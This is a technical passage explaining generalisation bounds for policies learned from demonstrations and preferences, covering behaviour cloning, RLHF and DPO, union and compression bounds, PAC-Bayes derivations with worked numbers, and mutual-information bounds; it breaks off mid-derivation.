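# How well do policies learned from demonstrations or preferences generalise? PAC-Bayesian and information-theoretic bounds

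## What does a generalisation bound say about a learned policy?

A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A robot's policy may map a camera image to an arm movement, while a language model's maps a prompt to a response. Engineers train many policies on human data, such as recordings of an expert at work (demonstrations) or judgements about which of two responses is better (comparisons). The data are finite, and the policy will later meet situations they don't include. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much worse the policy can do in those situations than its performance on the data suggests. Every bound depends on conditions, mainly about how the data were generated, and holds only with a stated probability, because any sample can be unrepresentative by chance.

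Learning theorists first proved bounds of this kind for classifiers, such as programs that sort photographs. Bounds for policies are harder to prove because a policy's actions affect what it observes next, and because in preference learning nobody measures the quality of a response directly.

### Training on demonstrations and on comparisons

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as prediction. In the set-up of Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, an expert policy $\pi^*$ runs for $n$ episodes of $H$ decisions each ($H$ is the horizon), and the learner receives the observations $x$ and actions $a$ but no rewards. From a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies the learner picks the one that makes the expert's actions most probable, which means minimising the log loss

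$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i\mid x_h^i)}.$$

Older analyses count mismatched actions instead. A language model trained to predict the next token of human text minimises the same sum. The observation is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

Comparisons take a longer route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good responses, which yields the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. That policy then writes pairs of responses, and human labellers choose between them. To turn choices into scores one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model. It posits a hidden reward $r^*$ such that

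$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $y_1\succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A reward difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only differences matter, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$ by maximum likelihood under this formula.

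In the third phase reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected log ratio of the two policies' probabilities for responses that $\pi_\theta$ writes, and $\beta$ sets the price of leaving the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. The best policy under this objective has a closed form, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the optimum splits 73 to 27 at $\beta=1$, while at $\beta=0.1$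 the better-scored response takes more than 99.99%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves that closed form for the reward and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry model, which replaces the reward with log ratios between the policy and the reference policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that training then needs one classification loss on the comparisons, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

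### Gap and regret

Suppose a policy $\pi$ has a loss $\ell(\pi,z)$ between 0 and 1 on each case $z$, such as one attempt at a grasp. The empirical loss $\hat L(\pi)$ is the average loss over the $n$ sampled cases, and the population loss $L(\pi)$ is the expected loss over the distribution that produced them. The generalisation gap is the difference, $L(\pi)-\hat L(\pi)$. Regret compares the policy with another policy. In imitation, it is the expert's expected total reward minus the learned policy's, $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$.

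A policy with a smaller generalisation gap can have a larger regret. A driving policy that always steers straight might leave the road on 60% of the training stretches and 60% of new ones. Its gap is zero, but if the expert leaves the road on 5%, its regret is 55 points. A policy that has memorised its training stretches might fail on 0% of those and 8% of new ones, which gives a gap of 8 points but a regret of only 3. Similarly, Alquier (2021) points out in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* that a certificate proving the error is at most 0.12 does not show whether a larger sample would improve on 0.12 or whether that is already the best the class can do.

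Papers also use "generalisation error" to mean different things. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) defines it as the distance between the objective measured on sampled prompts with the learned reward and the objective on all prompts with the true reward. This error includes the reward model's mistakes as well as sampling noise, so adding prompts alone will not reduce it to zero.

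### Three meanings of "out of sample"

Suppose a robot has learned to pick up mugs from 500 demonstrations. The mildest out-of-sample case is a new mug position drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The generalisation gap concerns only this case, and a held-out set of demonstrations measures it directly.

The robot can also create unfamiliar situations itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to a camera view found in no demonstration. In the notation of *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), behaviour cloning minimises a loss averaged over the teacher's state distribution, $d_{\pi_e}$, but the deployed student encounters states from its own distribution, $d_{\pi_\theta}$. A policy that errs on 1% of the teacher's states, independently each time, completes 100 decisions without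 an error only roughly 37% of the time, and the demonstrations contain no evidence about what it does after an error. *Physical AI* therefore recommends complementing validation loss with rollouts of the full task. DAgger addresses this problem during training by asking the teacher for the right action in states the student has visited.

Finally, the environment may change, for example through a new gripper, a wet floor or a different population of users. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a learner trained offline on demonstrations and tested where the dynamics may differ arbitrarily. It obtains guarantees by letting the learner stop partway through a trajectory and by giving it unlabelled trajectories from the new environment. Some such concession seems unavoidable, because the original demonstrations don't constrain arbitrary new dynamics.

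Preference learning has the same divisions. Tang and colleagues separate prompt shift, where users' prompts differ from those the labellers saw, from policy shift, where the trained policy produces responses that the reference policy seldom produced. Coverage describes how well the labelled data represent what the policy now does.

What a theorem about independent draws covers depends on what counts as one draw. If each draw is a recorded expert trajectory, the sample doesn't include the policy's own mistakes. It does include them if each draw is a complete episode run by the finished policy. In both cases, the theorem doesn't cover a changed world.

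### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

Four quantities recur in the bounds. As a running example, suppose the trained policy $P$ gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1, while the reference $Q$ gives each probability 0.5.

The KL divergence $\sum P\log(P/Q)$ is $0.9\log 1.8+0.1\log 0.2\approx 0.37$ nats (natural logarithms give nats, and base 2 gives bits). Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.51, so the order matters. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives an extreme example. The divergence of a die that lands only on even numbers from a fair die is $\log 2$, but the divergence of the fair die from the even-only die is infinite, because the fair die can land on odd numbers and the even-only die cannot. Likewise, an expert's divergence from a learner is infinite if the learner gives zero probability to anything the expert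 does.

The squared Hellinger distance $\sum(\sqrt P-\sqrt Q)^2$ does not have this problem. It is symmetric and lies between 0 and 2 (some authors halve it). It is 0.21 in the running example and 0.59 for the two dice. Foster and colleagues use it to compare the learner's distribution over whole episodes with the expert's.

The chi-squared divergence, $\sum(P-Q)^2/Q$, is 0.64 here. It is never smaller than the KL divergence and can be much larger where $Q$ is small. If there are only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives one of them probability 0.001 while the trained policy gives it 0.5, KL is about 2.8 and chi-squared is about 249. This sensitivity makes chi-squared useful for studying reward models, because their training data contain few examples of responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

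The mutual information between the sample and the learner's output measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the sample is a single comparison, equally likely to favour A or B. If the learner always outputs a preference for the winner, the mutual information is $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, or one bit. If it ignores the comparison, the mutual information is zero. If it follows the comparison with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite, the mutual information is 0.37 nats. This matches the KL example because mutual information is the average KL divergence of the output's distribution given the sample from its overall distribution.

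Mutual information can also be used to prove limits that apply to every learner. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) shows that if the truth is one of $M$ equally likely options, an estimate that has $I$ nats of mutual information with it is wrong with probability at least $1-(I+\log 2)/\log M$. For 1,000 options and 3 nats, the probability of error is at least 46%.

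### One policy, fixed in advance

The simplest bound needs a policy chosen before anyone draws the $n$ test cases, independent draws, and a loss between 0 and 1. Write $D=L(\pi)-\hat L(\pi)$ for the gap. Alquier derives the result in three moves. For any $t>0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(D>s)=\Pr\big(e^{ntD}>e^{nts}\big)\le \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{ntD}\big]}{e^{nts}}.$$

Independence and boundedness then give Hoeffding's inequality, $\mathbb{E}[e^{ntD}]\le e^{nt^2/8}$. The choice $t=4s$ makes the resulting expression as small as possible and leaves $\Pr(D>s)\le e^{-2ns^2}$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$, one finds that with probability at least $1-\delta$

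$$L(\pi)\le\hat L(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If a fixed policy fails 100 times in 1,000 independent trials and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 3.9 points and the failure rate is at most 13.9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials. Reducing $\delta$ by a factor of 50, to 0.001, widens the margin only to 5.9 points.

The phrase "with probability at least $1-\delta$" refers to the random draw of the trials. If a team repeated the test with new sets of 1,000 trials, at most 5% of the limits it computed would fall below the true failure rate. The limit from any single set is either right or wrong. The 95% is not the policy's success rate, and a limit on the average failure rate does not guarantee anything about a particular mug.

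The margin grows in proportion to the range of the loss. In RLHF the quantity to average is a reward minus $\beta$ times a log ratio. Log ratios are unbounded, so practitioners often clip them to $[-\tau,\tau]$. Tang and colleagues show that with rewards in $[0,1]$ the margin then grows by a factor of $1+2\beta\tau$. Their bound has one term for the $n$ prompts and another for the $K$ responses sampled per prompt. Sampling more responses shrinks only the second term, so it cannot make up for too few prompts.

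### Choosing among candidates

Training breaks the condition that the policy be fixed in advance, because the learned policy depends on the data. As an artificial example, suppose 1,000 policies each fail at random half the time, and all are tested on the same 100 cases. Any given policy has about a 0.6% chance of failing 37 times or fewer, but the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. If a team then picks the policy with the fewest failures and applies the single-policy formula with $\delta=0.05$, it adds 12.2 points to the observed failure rate and reports a bound of 49.2% or lower. The true failure rate is 50%, so the bound is wrong more than 99% of the time, when it should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

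The repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of $M$ bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each candidate has probability at most $e^{-2ns^2}$ of a gap above $s$, so all $M$ stay within $s$ except with probability $Me^{-2ns^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives, for every candidate at once and therefore for whichever one the team picks,

$$L(\pi)\le\hat L(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

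In the example the margin rises to 22.3 points, and a policy with 37 failures gets a correct limit of 59.3%. The number of trials needed for a given margin grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, $M$, because the probability of a large gap falls exponentially in $n$. A thousandfold increase in $M$ needs only 3.3 times as many trials to keep the original margin. Bounds of this form are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The argument works for any finite list. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) the $M$ items are reference points in a space of user preferences, and the model is the same throughout.

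Selection of this kind happens with real preference data. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes between two anonymous responses. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test variants privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but this does not affect the statistical point. For a bounded score such as a win rate, a margin of error that accounts for choosing among 27 variants is about 45% wider at $\delta=0.05$ than the margin for a single variant.

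A bound that holds for all candidates at once also gives some control of regret. Suppose every gap is at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction (this takes $2M$ in place of $M$), and the learner picks the candidate $\hat\pi$ with the lowest empirical loss. Then

$$L(\hat\pi)\le\hat L(\hat\pi)+\varepsilon\le\hat L(\pi_{\mathrm{best}})+\varepsilon\le L(\pi_{\mathrm{best}})+2\varepsilon.$$

The learned policy is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best policy in the class. To compare it with the expert, we must also assume realisability, which means that the class contains the expert's policy or one at least as good.

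The list has to include every policy that the procedure could have returned. For a choice among ten finished checkpoints on fresh test data, $M$ is 10. For training itself, $M$ is the size of the whole class. A small neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, whose logarithm is about 22 million. With 10,000 independent training cases, the margin is then about 33, so the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most 3,300%. This bound is vacuous because a failure rate cannot exceed 100% anyway. The network may still generalise well, but the argument cannot show it because it gives equal weight to every parameter setting, including those that training would almost never reach. PAC-Bayes bounds replace $\log M$ with a KL divergence between two distributions over policies, one fixed before seeing the data and one chosen after.

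## How does PAC-Bayes bound a policy chosen after seeing the data?

The union bound gave each of the $M$ candidates an equal share, $\delta/M$, of the permitted failure probability, but the argument also works with unequal shares. Suppose that before drawing the sample an engineer gives each policy a weight $P(\pi)$, with weights that sum to at most 1, and lets policy $\pi$ exceed its limit with probability at most $P(\pi)\,\delta$. These probabilities still sum to at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy on the list therefore satisfies

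$$L(\pi)\le\hat L(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(\pi)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

*PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) starts from this inequality and notes that $\log 1/P(\pi)$ can be read as the length of a description of the policy. For a policy with weight 1/100, this term is $\log 100\approx4.6$, even if the list of policies is infinite. If the engineer guessed badly and gave the best policy a tiny weight, its bound is loose but still correct.

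### Paying by the bit

Compression supplies such weights for large networks. Before seeing the sample, fix a code that writes each policy as a string of bits, so that no string is the beginning of another. If $C(\pi)$ is the length of a policy's string, Kraft's inequality guarantees that the numbers $2^{-C(\pi)}$ sum to at most 1, so they can serve as the weights. Then $\log 1/P(\pi)=C(\pi)\log 2$, and the bound becomes

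$$L(\pi)\le\hat L(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\log 2+\log\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

An ordinary compressed file doesn't mark its own end, so one must also record its length. For a file of $C$ bits, this adds roughly $2\log_2 C$ bits, or about 25 when $C = 7{,}200$.

The small network of the previous section takes 32 million bits to write out in full, and with 10,000 cases its bound was vacuous. A margin of 50 points at $\delta=0.05$ would require compressing it to a string of about 7,200 bits. A margin of 10 points would require 284 bits, the length of a short sentence. Such compression is more feasible than these figures suggest, because only the string's length enters the bound. The decoder that rebuilds the network from the string can be any size, provided that it doesn't depend on the sample. It may even contain a whole pretrained model, so that the string has to describe only what fine-tuning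 changed.

### From one policy to a distribution

Assigning a prior weight to each policy works poorly when the parameters are real numbers. A smooth prior density gives any exact parameter setting probability zero, so $\log 1/P(\pi)$ is infinite. Rounding the parameters makes this term finite, but digits that barely affect behaviour still increase it.

PAC-Bayes instead lets the learner return a distribution $Q$ over policies. Each time the system acts on a new case, it draws a policy from $Q$ and follows it. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, calls the corresponding classifier a Gibbs classifier and stresses that it makes a fresh draw for every prediction. $L(Q)$ and $\hat L(Q)$ denote the population and empirical losses averaged over that draw. The prior $P$ is a distribution over policies that the learner fixes before seeing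 the sample, and the posterior $Q$ is any distribution it chooses afterwards. (These letters are standard in PAC-Bayes, though the running example above used them the other way round.) The names "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but $Q$ need not come from Bayes' rule and $P$ need not represent anyone's beliefs.

The bound penalises $Q$ by $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. If the learner discards everything outside a region that holds a fraction $m$ of the prior's weight, and keeps the prior's proportions inside it, the divergence is exactly $\log(1/m)$. A KL of 10 therefore corresponds to keeping about one part in 22,000 of the prior's weight. A large network can have a small KL if many of its parameter settings perform the task about equally well.

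### The proof

Let $h$ be any function that assigns a number to each policy. For every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim Q}[h(\pi)]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}\big[e^{h(\pi)}\big].$$

This step is the change of measure, often named after Donsker and Varadhan. It trades an average under $Q$, which depends on the data, for an average under $P$, which doesn't. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, derives it from an identity. Let $P_h$ be the prior reweighted in proportion to $e^{h}$. Writing out the definition of KL gives

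$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_h)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)-\mathbb{E}_Q[h]+\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^h],$$

and the left-hand side is never negative. As a check, take two policies with equal prior weight, let $h$ be 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and let $Q$ give the first a probability of 0.9. The average under $Q$ is 0.9, and the limit is $0.37+0.62=0.99$. The two sides agree only when $Q$ equals $P_h$, which here splits 73 to 27.

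The best RLHF policy at $\beta=1$ had the same split, because RLHF also balances an average against a KL penalty. The RLHF penalty compares distributions over responses, whereas the PAC-Bayes penalty compares distributions over policies.

Now choose $h$ to be large for policies whose training loss is misleading: $h(\pi)=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(\pi)\|L(\pi))$. Here

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

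is the binary KL, the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proves that for any one policy and $n\ge8$ independent cases, the average of $e^{h(\pi)}$ over random samples is at most $2\sqrt n$. The worst case for losses between 0 and 1 is that every loss is exactly 0 or 1. For such losses the true failure rate cancels out of the calculation and leaves a sum that depends only on $n$.

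Let $X=\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}[e^{h(\pi)}]$, a single number computed from the sample. Because the limit $2\sqrt n$ holds for each policy, the mean of $X$ over samples is also at most $2\sqrt n$. This step swaps the averages over samples and policies, which is valid only if $P$ is the same for every sample. Markov's inequality then gives $X\le 2\sqrt n/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

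$X$ doesn't involve $Q$. Whenever $X$ is this small, the change of measure therefore holds for every posterior at once, including one that the learner picked after studying the data. Since the binary KL is convex, the divergence between the averaged losses is at most the average divergence (Jensen's inequality), and the result is

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

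Maurer says Markov's inequality is the loosest step. Tightening the $2\sqrt n$ would gain little, because Maurer also shows that the average it bounds is at least $\sqrt n$ for losses of 0 or 1.

### Two ways to read off a number

The theorem limits a divergence, while an engineer wants a limit on $L(Q)$. The tighter way to get one is to find by numerical search the largest $q$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(Q)\|q)$ does not exceed the right-hand side. A simpler way uses Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(p\|q)\ge2(p-q)^2$, and gives the square-root form:

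$$L(Q)\le\hat L(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Take $n=1000$, an empirical loss of 0.05, a KL of 10 and $\delta=0.05$. The logarithmic term is 7.14, so the square root is $\sqrt{17.14/2000}\approx0.093$ and the limit is 0.143. Inverting the binary KL gives 0.101. Other values of the KL, with the rest unchanged, give these limits:

| KL from prior to posterior | Square-root form | Inverted binary KL |
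|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| 1,000 | 76.0% | 71.4% |

Inversion helps most when the training loss is small, because the failure rate of a policy that rarely fails varies less from sample to sample. With no training failures and a KL of 10, inversion gives an upper bound of 1.7% on the expected loss, compared with 9.3% from the square-root bound. With the same KL and a training loss of 50%, the bounds are 59.2% and 59.3%.

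These formulas developed over several years. McAllester's square-root theorem of 2003 has $\log n+2$ in place of $\log(2\sqrt n)$ and gives 15.5% in the example. Seeger stated the binary-KL form with $\log\frac{n+1}{\delta}$, which gives 10.6%, and used convex duality to shorten McAllester's proof. Maurer halved the logarithm's dependence on $n$. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues later showed, in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*, that the bounds known at the time were special cases of one general theorem.

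Catoni's version has no $\log n$ at all. It uses a positive number $\lambda$ chosen in advance:

$$L(Q)\le\frac{1-\exp\!\big(-\frac{\lambda}{n}\hat L(Q)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\big)}{1-\exp(-\lambda/n)}.$$

With $\lambda=667$, the example gives a bound of 9.3%, the tightest of all. But that value is best only for this training loss and this KL, which nobody knows beforehand, and with $\lambda=200$ the bound is 12.5%. We can try several values and keep the best if we apply a union bound over them, which loosens the result.

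For a fixed $\lambda$, minimising this bound is equivalent to minimising $\hat L(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/\lambda$. By the change-of-measure identity, the best posterior is the prior reweighted by $e^{-\lambda\hat L(\pi)}$, which is a Gibbs distribution. McAllester derives the same kind of posterior from the square-root form. At $\lambda=100$, if one policy's training loss is 0.05 lower than another's, the reweighting multiplies its weight relative to the other's by $e^{5}\approx148$.

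All these formulas assume a loss between 0 and 1, but the log loss that behaviour cloning minimises has no upper limit. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) uses a version for unbounded losses, which replaces Maurer's constant with the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda(L(\pi)-\hat L(\pi))}$ over the prior and over samples. To control this term, the paper assumes that each predictor's loss has a limit, which may differ between predictors.

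### What the prior may depend on

The swap of averages in the proof requires only that the prior not depend on the $n$ cases in the bound. The prior can therefore come from physics, a simulator, an older model, the network's architecture or any independent data set. It can even depend on the unknown distribution that generates the cases. Catoni uses such priors as a theoretical device and then bounds the resulting KL from the sample. The requirement also applies to a prior's parameters. Seeger's priors, for example, have adjustable kernel parameters that set how smooth the functions are, and Seeger notes that these must be fixed beforehand. Tuning a prior's width to minimise the bound breaks the rule, unless the widths come from a finite list and the bound includes a penalty for choosing among them.

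A prior gives a tighter bound if it already puts weight near the parameters that training will reach. For two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions over parameters with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, the KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. If the prior is centred on the starting parameters and training moves each of a million parameters by 0.01, the squared distance is 100, and with $\sigma=0.1$ the KL is 5,000. Starting ten times closer to the trained parameters reduces the KL to 50. Raising $\sigma$ also reduces the KL, but it adds noise to the parameters, which usually makes the policy fail more often.

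Catoni also identifies the prior that gives the smallest KL on average. It is the average of the posteriors the learner would produce over all possible samples. With this prior, the expected KL equals the mutual information between the sample and the learned policy, which is the starting point of the next section. Computing this prior requires knowing the data distribution.

Demonstrations offer a practical way to construct the prior. In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) train robot policies in two stages. In the first stage, a neural network learns to reproduce an expert's actions from the observations and a short vector of random numbers, $z$. Different values of $z$ produce different versions of the expert's behaviour, such as grasping a mug at different points on its rim. They then freeze the network's weights, so that each $z$ determines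 one policy, and use the standard Gaussian distribution over $z$ as the prior.

In the second stage, the robot trains in a new set of simulated environments, and an optimiser shifts and narrows the distribution over $z$ to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The KL term is between two distributions over a short vector, so the network's many weights add nothing to it.

Only the fresh environments count towards $n$, so Ren and colleagues can allow the demonstrations to come from a different distribution. The guarantee still holds if the expert is clumsy, but poor demonstrations weaken it, because the posterior must then either be far from the prior or have a high empirical cost. The guarantee bounds the cost of the task itself, not how closely the robot resembles the expert.

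### An environment as a data point

The theorem needs independent cases, but the decisions within one robot episode depend heavily on one another. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, avoid the difficulty by treating a whole environment as one data point. An environment is everything outside the robot that affects the outcome, such as the layout of obstacles, the object to grasp, gusts of wind and the starting position. Running a policy in an environment produces a trajectory (a rollout), and a cost function scores the trajectory between 0 and 1. The translation is as follows:

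| Supervised learning | Control |
|---|---|
| Input | Environment |
| Predictor | Policy, together with the rollouts it produces |
| Predicted label | Trajectory |
| Loss | Cost of the rollout |

The robot's dynamics can be arbitrarily complicated because the proof uses only the final cost. Each case is a complete episode, so the sample includes the policy's own mistakes. But $n$ is then the number of environments, so a thousand episodes of a hundred decisions each give $n = 1{,}000$, not 100,000.

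This reduction also requires being able to run any candidate policy in every training environment, in simulation or on the real machine. Behaviour cloning from an expert's recordings alone does not meet this requirement, so it needs the likelihood-based theory covered later.

Majumdar and colleagues minimise the square-root form during training and then report the tighter inverted form. When a cost such as "collided or not" has no useful gradient, they train on a smooth substitute but compute the final bound with the real cost. Because they cannot calculate the average cost over all policies in $Q$ exactly, they draw a large number of policies from $Q$, measure their costs and add a margin for the sampling error. This margin has its own failure probability $\delta'$, so the whole guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'$.

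The bound can account for sensor noise and other randomness within a rollout without increasing the KL, because we can treat the noise as additional parameters that have the same distribution under the prior and the posterior.

For preference data, the theorem applies in the same way to the reward model. Each data point is a labelled comparison, and the loss is 1 if the reward model ranks the pair the wrong way round. If the comparisons are independent, the theorem bounds the rate of wrong rankings on new comparisons from the same source. Because of policy shift, it does not bound the true quality of a policy later optimised against that reward model.

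### What a single policy needs

The theorem bounds an average over $Q$, but a company usually ships one set of weights, which could perform much worse than that average. If $L(Q)$ is at most 10.1%, as in the example, up to 20% of the posterior probability could still be on policies that fail more than half the time.

One option is to let the policies vote. Seeger points out that a weighted majority vote between two labels errs at most twice as often as the random draw, because at least half of the weight must be wrong whenever the vote is wrong. This doubles the example's limit to 20.2%. Voting works less well for movement than for a choice between two labels. Half the weight may favour passing an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and averaging the two would cause a collision.

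Another option is to draw one policy from $Q$ and keep it. A line in the middle of Maurer's proof already covers this case. If one applies Markov's inequality there, before averaging over $Q$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the sample and the draw,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(\pi)\|L(\pi)\big)\le\frac{\log\frac{Q(\pi)}{P(\pi)}+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The bound for a single policy drawn from the posterior replaces the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio of posterior to prior density, with the log ratio at that policy. It holds for one learning procedure fixed in advance rather than for all posteriors at once, and its failure probability $\delta$ also includes the chance of an unlucky draw.

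Neither option certifies the trained weights, which are usually the centre of $Q$. Catoni suggests a posterior that contains only policies that behave exactly as the trained one does on the sample. Its complexity term is $\log(1/m)$, where $m$ is the prior weight of that set. To bound the trained policy's own loss, one must add the rate at which these policies disagree with it on new cases, which Catoni can compute only if the distribution of inputs is known. If the population loss is convex in the parameters around the solution, the policy with the average parameters does at least as well as the random draw does on average. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* relies on smoothness to turn a bound for the random draw into one for a single predictor. Intuitively, if small changes to the parameters barely alter the loss and $Q$ is concentrated near its centre, the average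 loss under $Q$ is close to the loss at the centre.

The compression bound doesn't have this problem because it applies directly to one policy, which is a strong reason to prefer it for large models that compress well.

### An easy task on which PAC-Bayes fails

Suppose a car should brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some unknown distance. Learning that distance from labelled examples is one of the easiest learning problems. With fewer than 50 examples, any rule that picks a threshold consistent with them has an error below 25% with 99% confidence, however finely distance is measured. Livni and Moran prove in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* that PAC-Bayes cannot explain this success in general.

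Their theorem concerns thresholds on the whole numbers. For any learning algorithm, any sample size and any number $N$, however large, there is a distribution of examples, perfectly consistent with some threshold, on which the algorithm does badly. With probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either its error exceeds 25% or the KL from the prior exceeds $N$. This holds for every prior, even one designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

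Livni and Moran's proof uses Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics that studies patterns that must appear in large structures. Any sufficiently large range of numbers contains a large subset on which the algorithm's output depends almost entirely on the relative order of the examples and hardly at all on their actual values. An algorithm that learns must switch from one label to the other at some point, and on this subset that point moves with the examples. Different samples therefore produce posteriors concentrated in very different places, so no single prior can be close to most of them.

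Computed PAC-Bayes bounds remain valid, but the result shows that for some algorithms and distributions they will be useless even though learning has succeeded. It doesn't settle how often this matters. The theorem's required sample size for a PAC-Bayes analysis grows like the iterated logarithm of the number of possible thresholds. The iterated logarithm is the number of times one must take a logarithm to get down to 1, so in base 2 it is only 5 for $2^{65536}$ thresholds.

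Real machines also store numbers with finite precision. If the braking distance is a 32-bit number, the KL of any single threshold under a uniform prior is $32\log2\approx22$. With 1,000 examples and no training errors, the inverted bound is 2.9%. In practice, a large bound would come mainly from allowing an infinite range of thresholds.

Livni and Moran point out that the KL can be kept small if the distribution of inputs is known. About $1/\varepsilon$ well-spaced thresholds then come close enough to all the others, and an algorithm that chooses only from these, with a uniform prior over them, has a KL of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This is consistent with the theorem because the algorithm here is designed using the distribution, while the theorem's bad distribution is chosen after the algorithm is fixed.

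According to the NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of the paper, reviewers objected that Livni and Moran had analysed a bound far from the tightest available, and the pair replied that even Seeger's bound can fail.

The most constructive reply is to change what the prior may depend on. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) restates the problem and develops conditional bounds that avoid it. These bounds treat the training sample as half of a pool of $2n$ cases, and the prior may depend on the pool but not on which half was used for training. Catoni had already used priors that depend on the training and test inputs together. Thresholds can label 2,000 points on a line in only 2,001 ways, however many thresholds exist, so a uniform prior over those labellings keeps the KL to at most $\log 2001\approx7.6$. The same approach works for any class whose number of distinct labellings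 grows slowly with the number of points, which a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension guarantees.

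## What do mutual-information bounds add?

A PAC-Bayes bound needs a prior and is loose if the prior is poorly chosen. Mutual-information bounds need no prior and limit the generalisation gap, averaged over possible samples, by how strongly the learned policy depends on the sample it was trained on. But the strength of this dependence varies with the unknown data distribution, so nobody can compute it from one sample. The bounds are therefore more useful for explaining why a training procedure generalises than for certifying a finished policy.

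### The derivation

Let $S$ be a sample of $n$ independent cases and $W$ the policy that training returns. Assume that each policy's loss on a random case is $\sigma$-subgaussian, roughly meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any loss between 0 and 1 is $1/2$-subgaussian.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, reuse the change of measure from the PAC-Bayes proof but apply it to pairs of a policy and a sample. In reality $W$ was trained on $S$. For comparison, imagine pairing $W$ with a fresh sample that it has never seen. The KL divergence of the real pairs from the imaginary ones is the mutual information $I(W;S)$. For any $\lambda>0$, the change of measure gives

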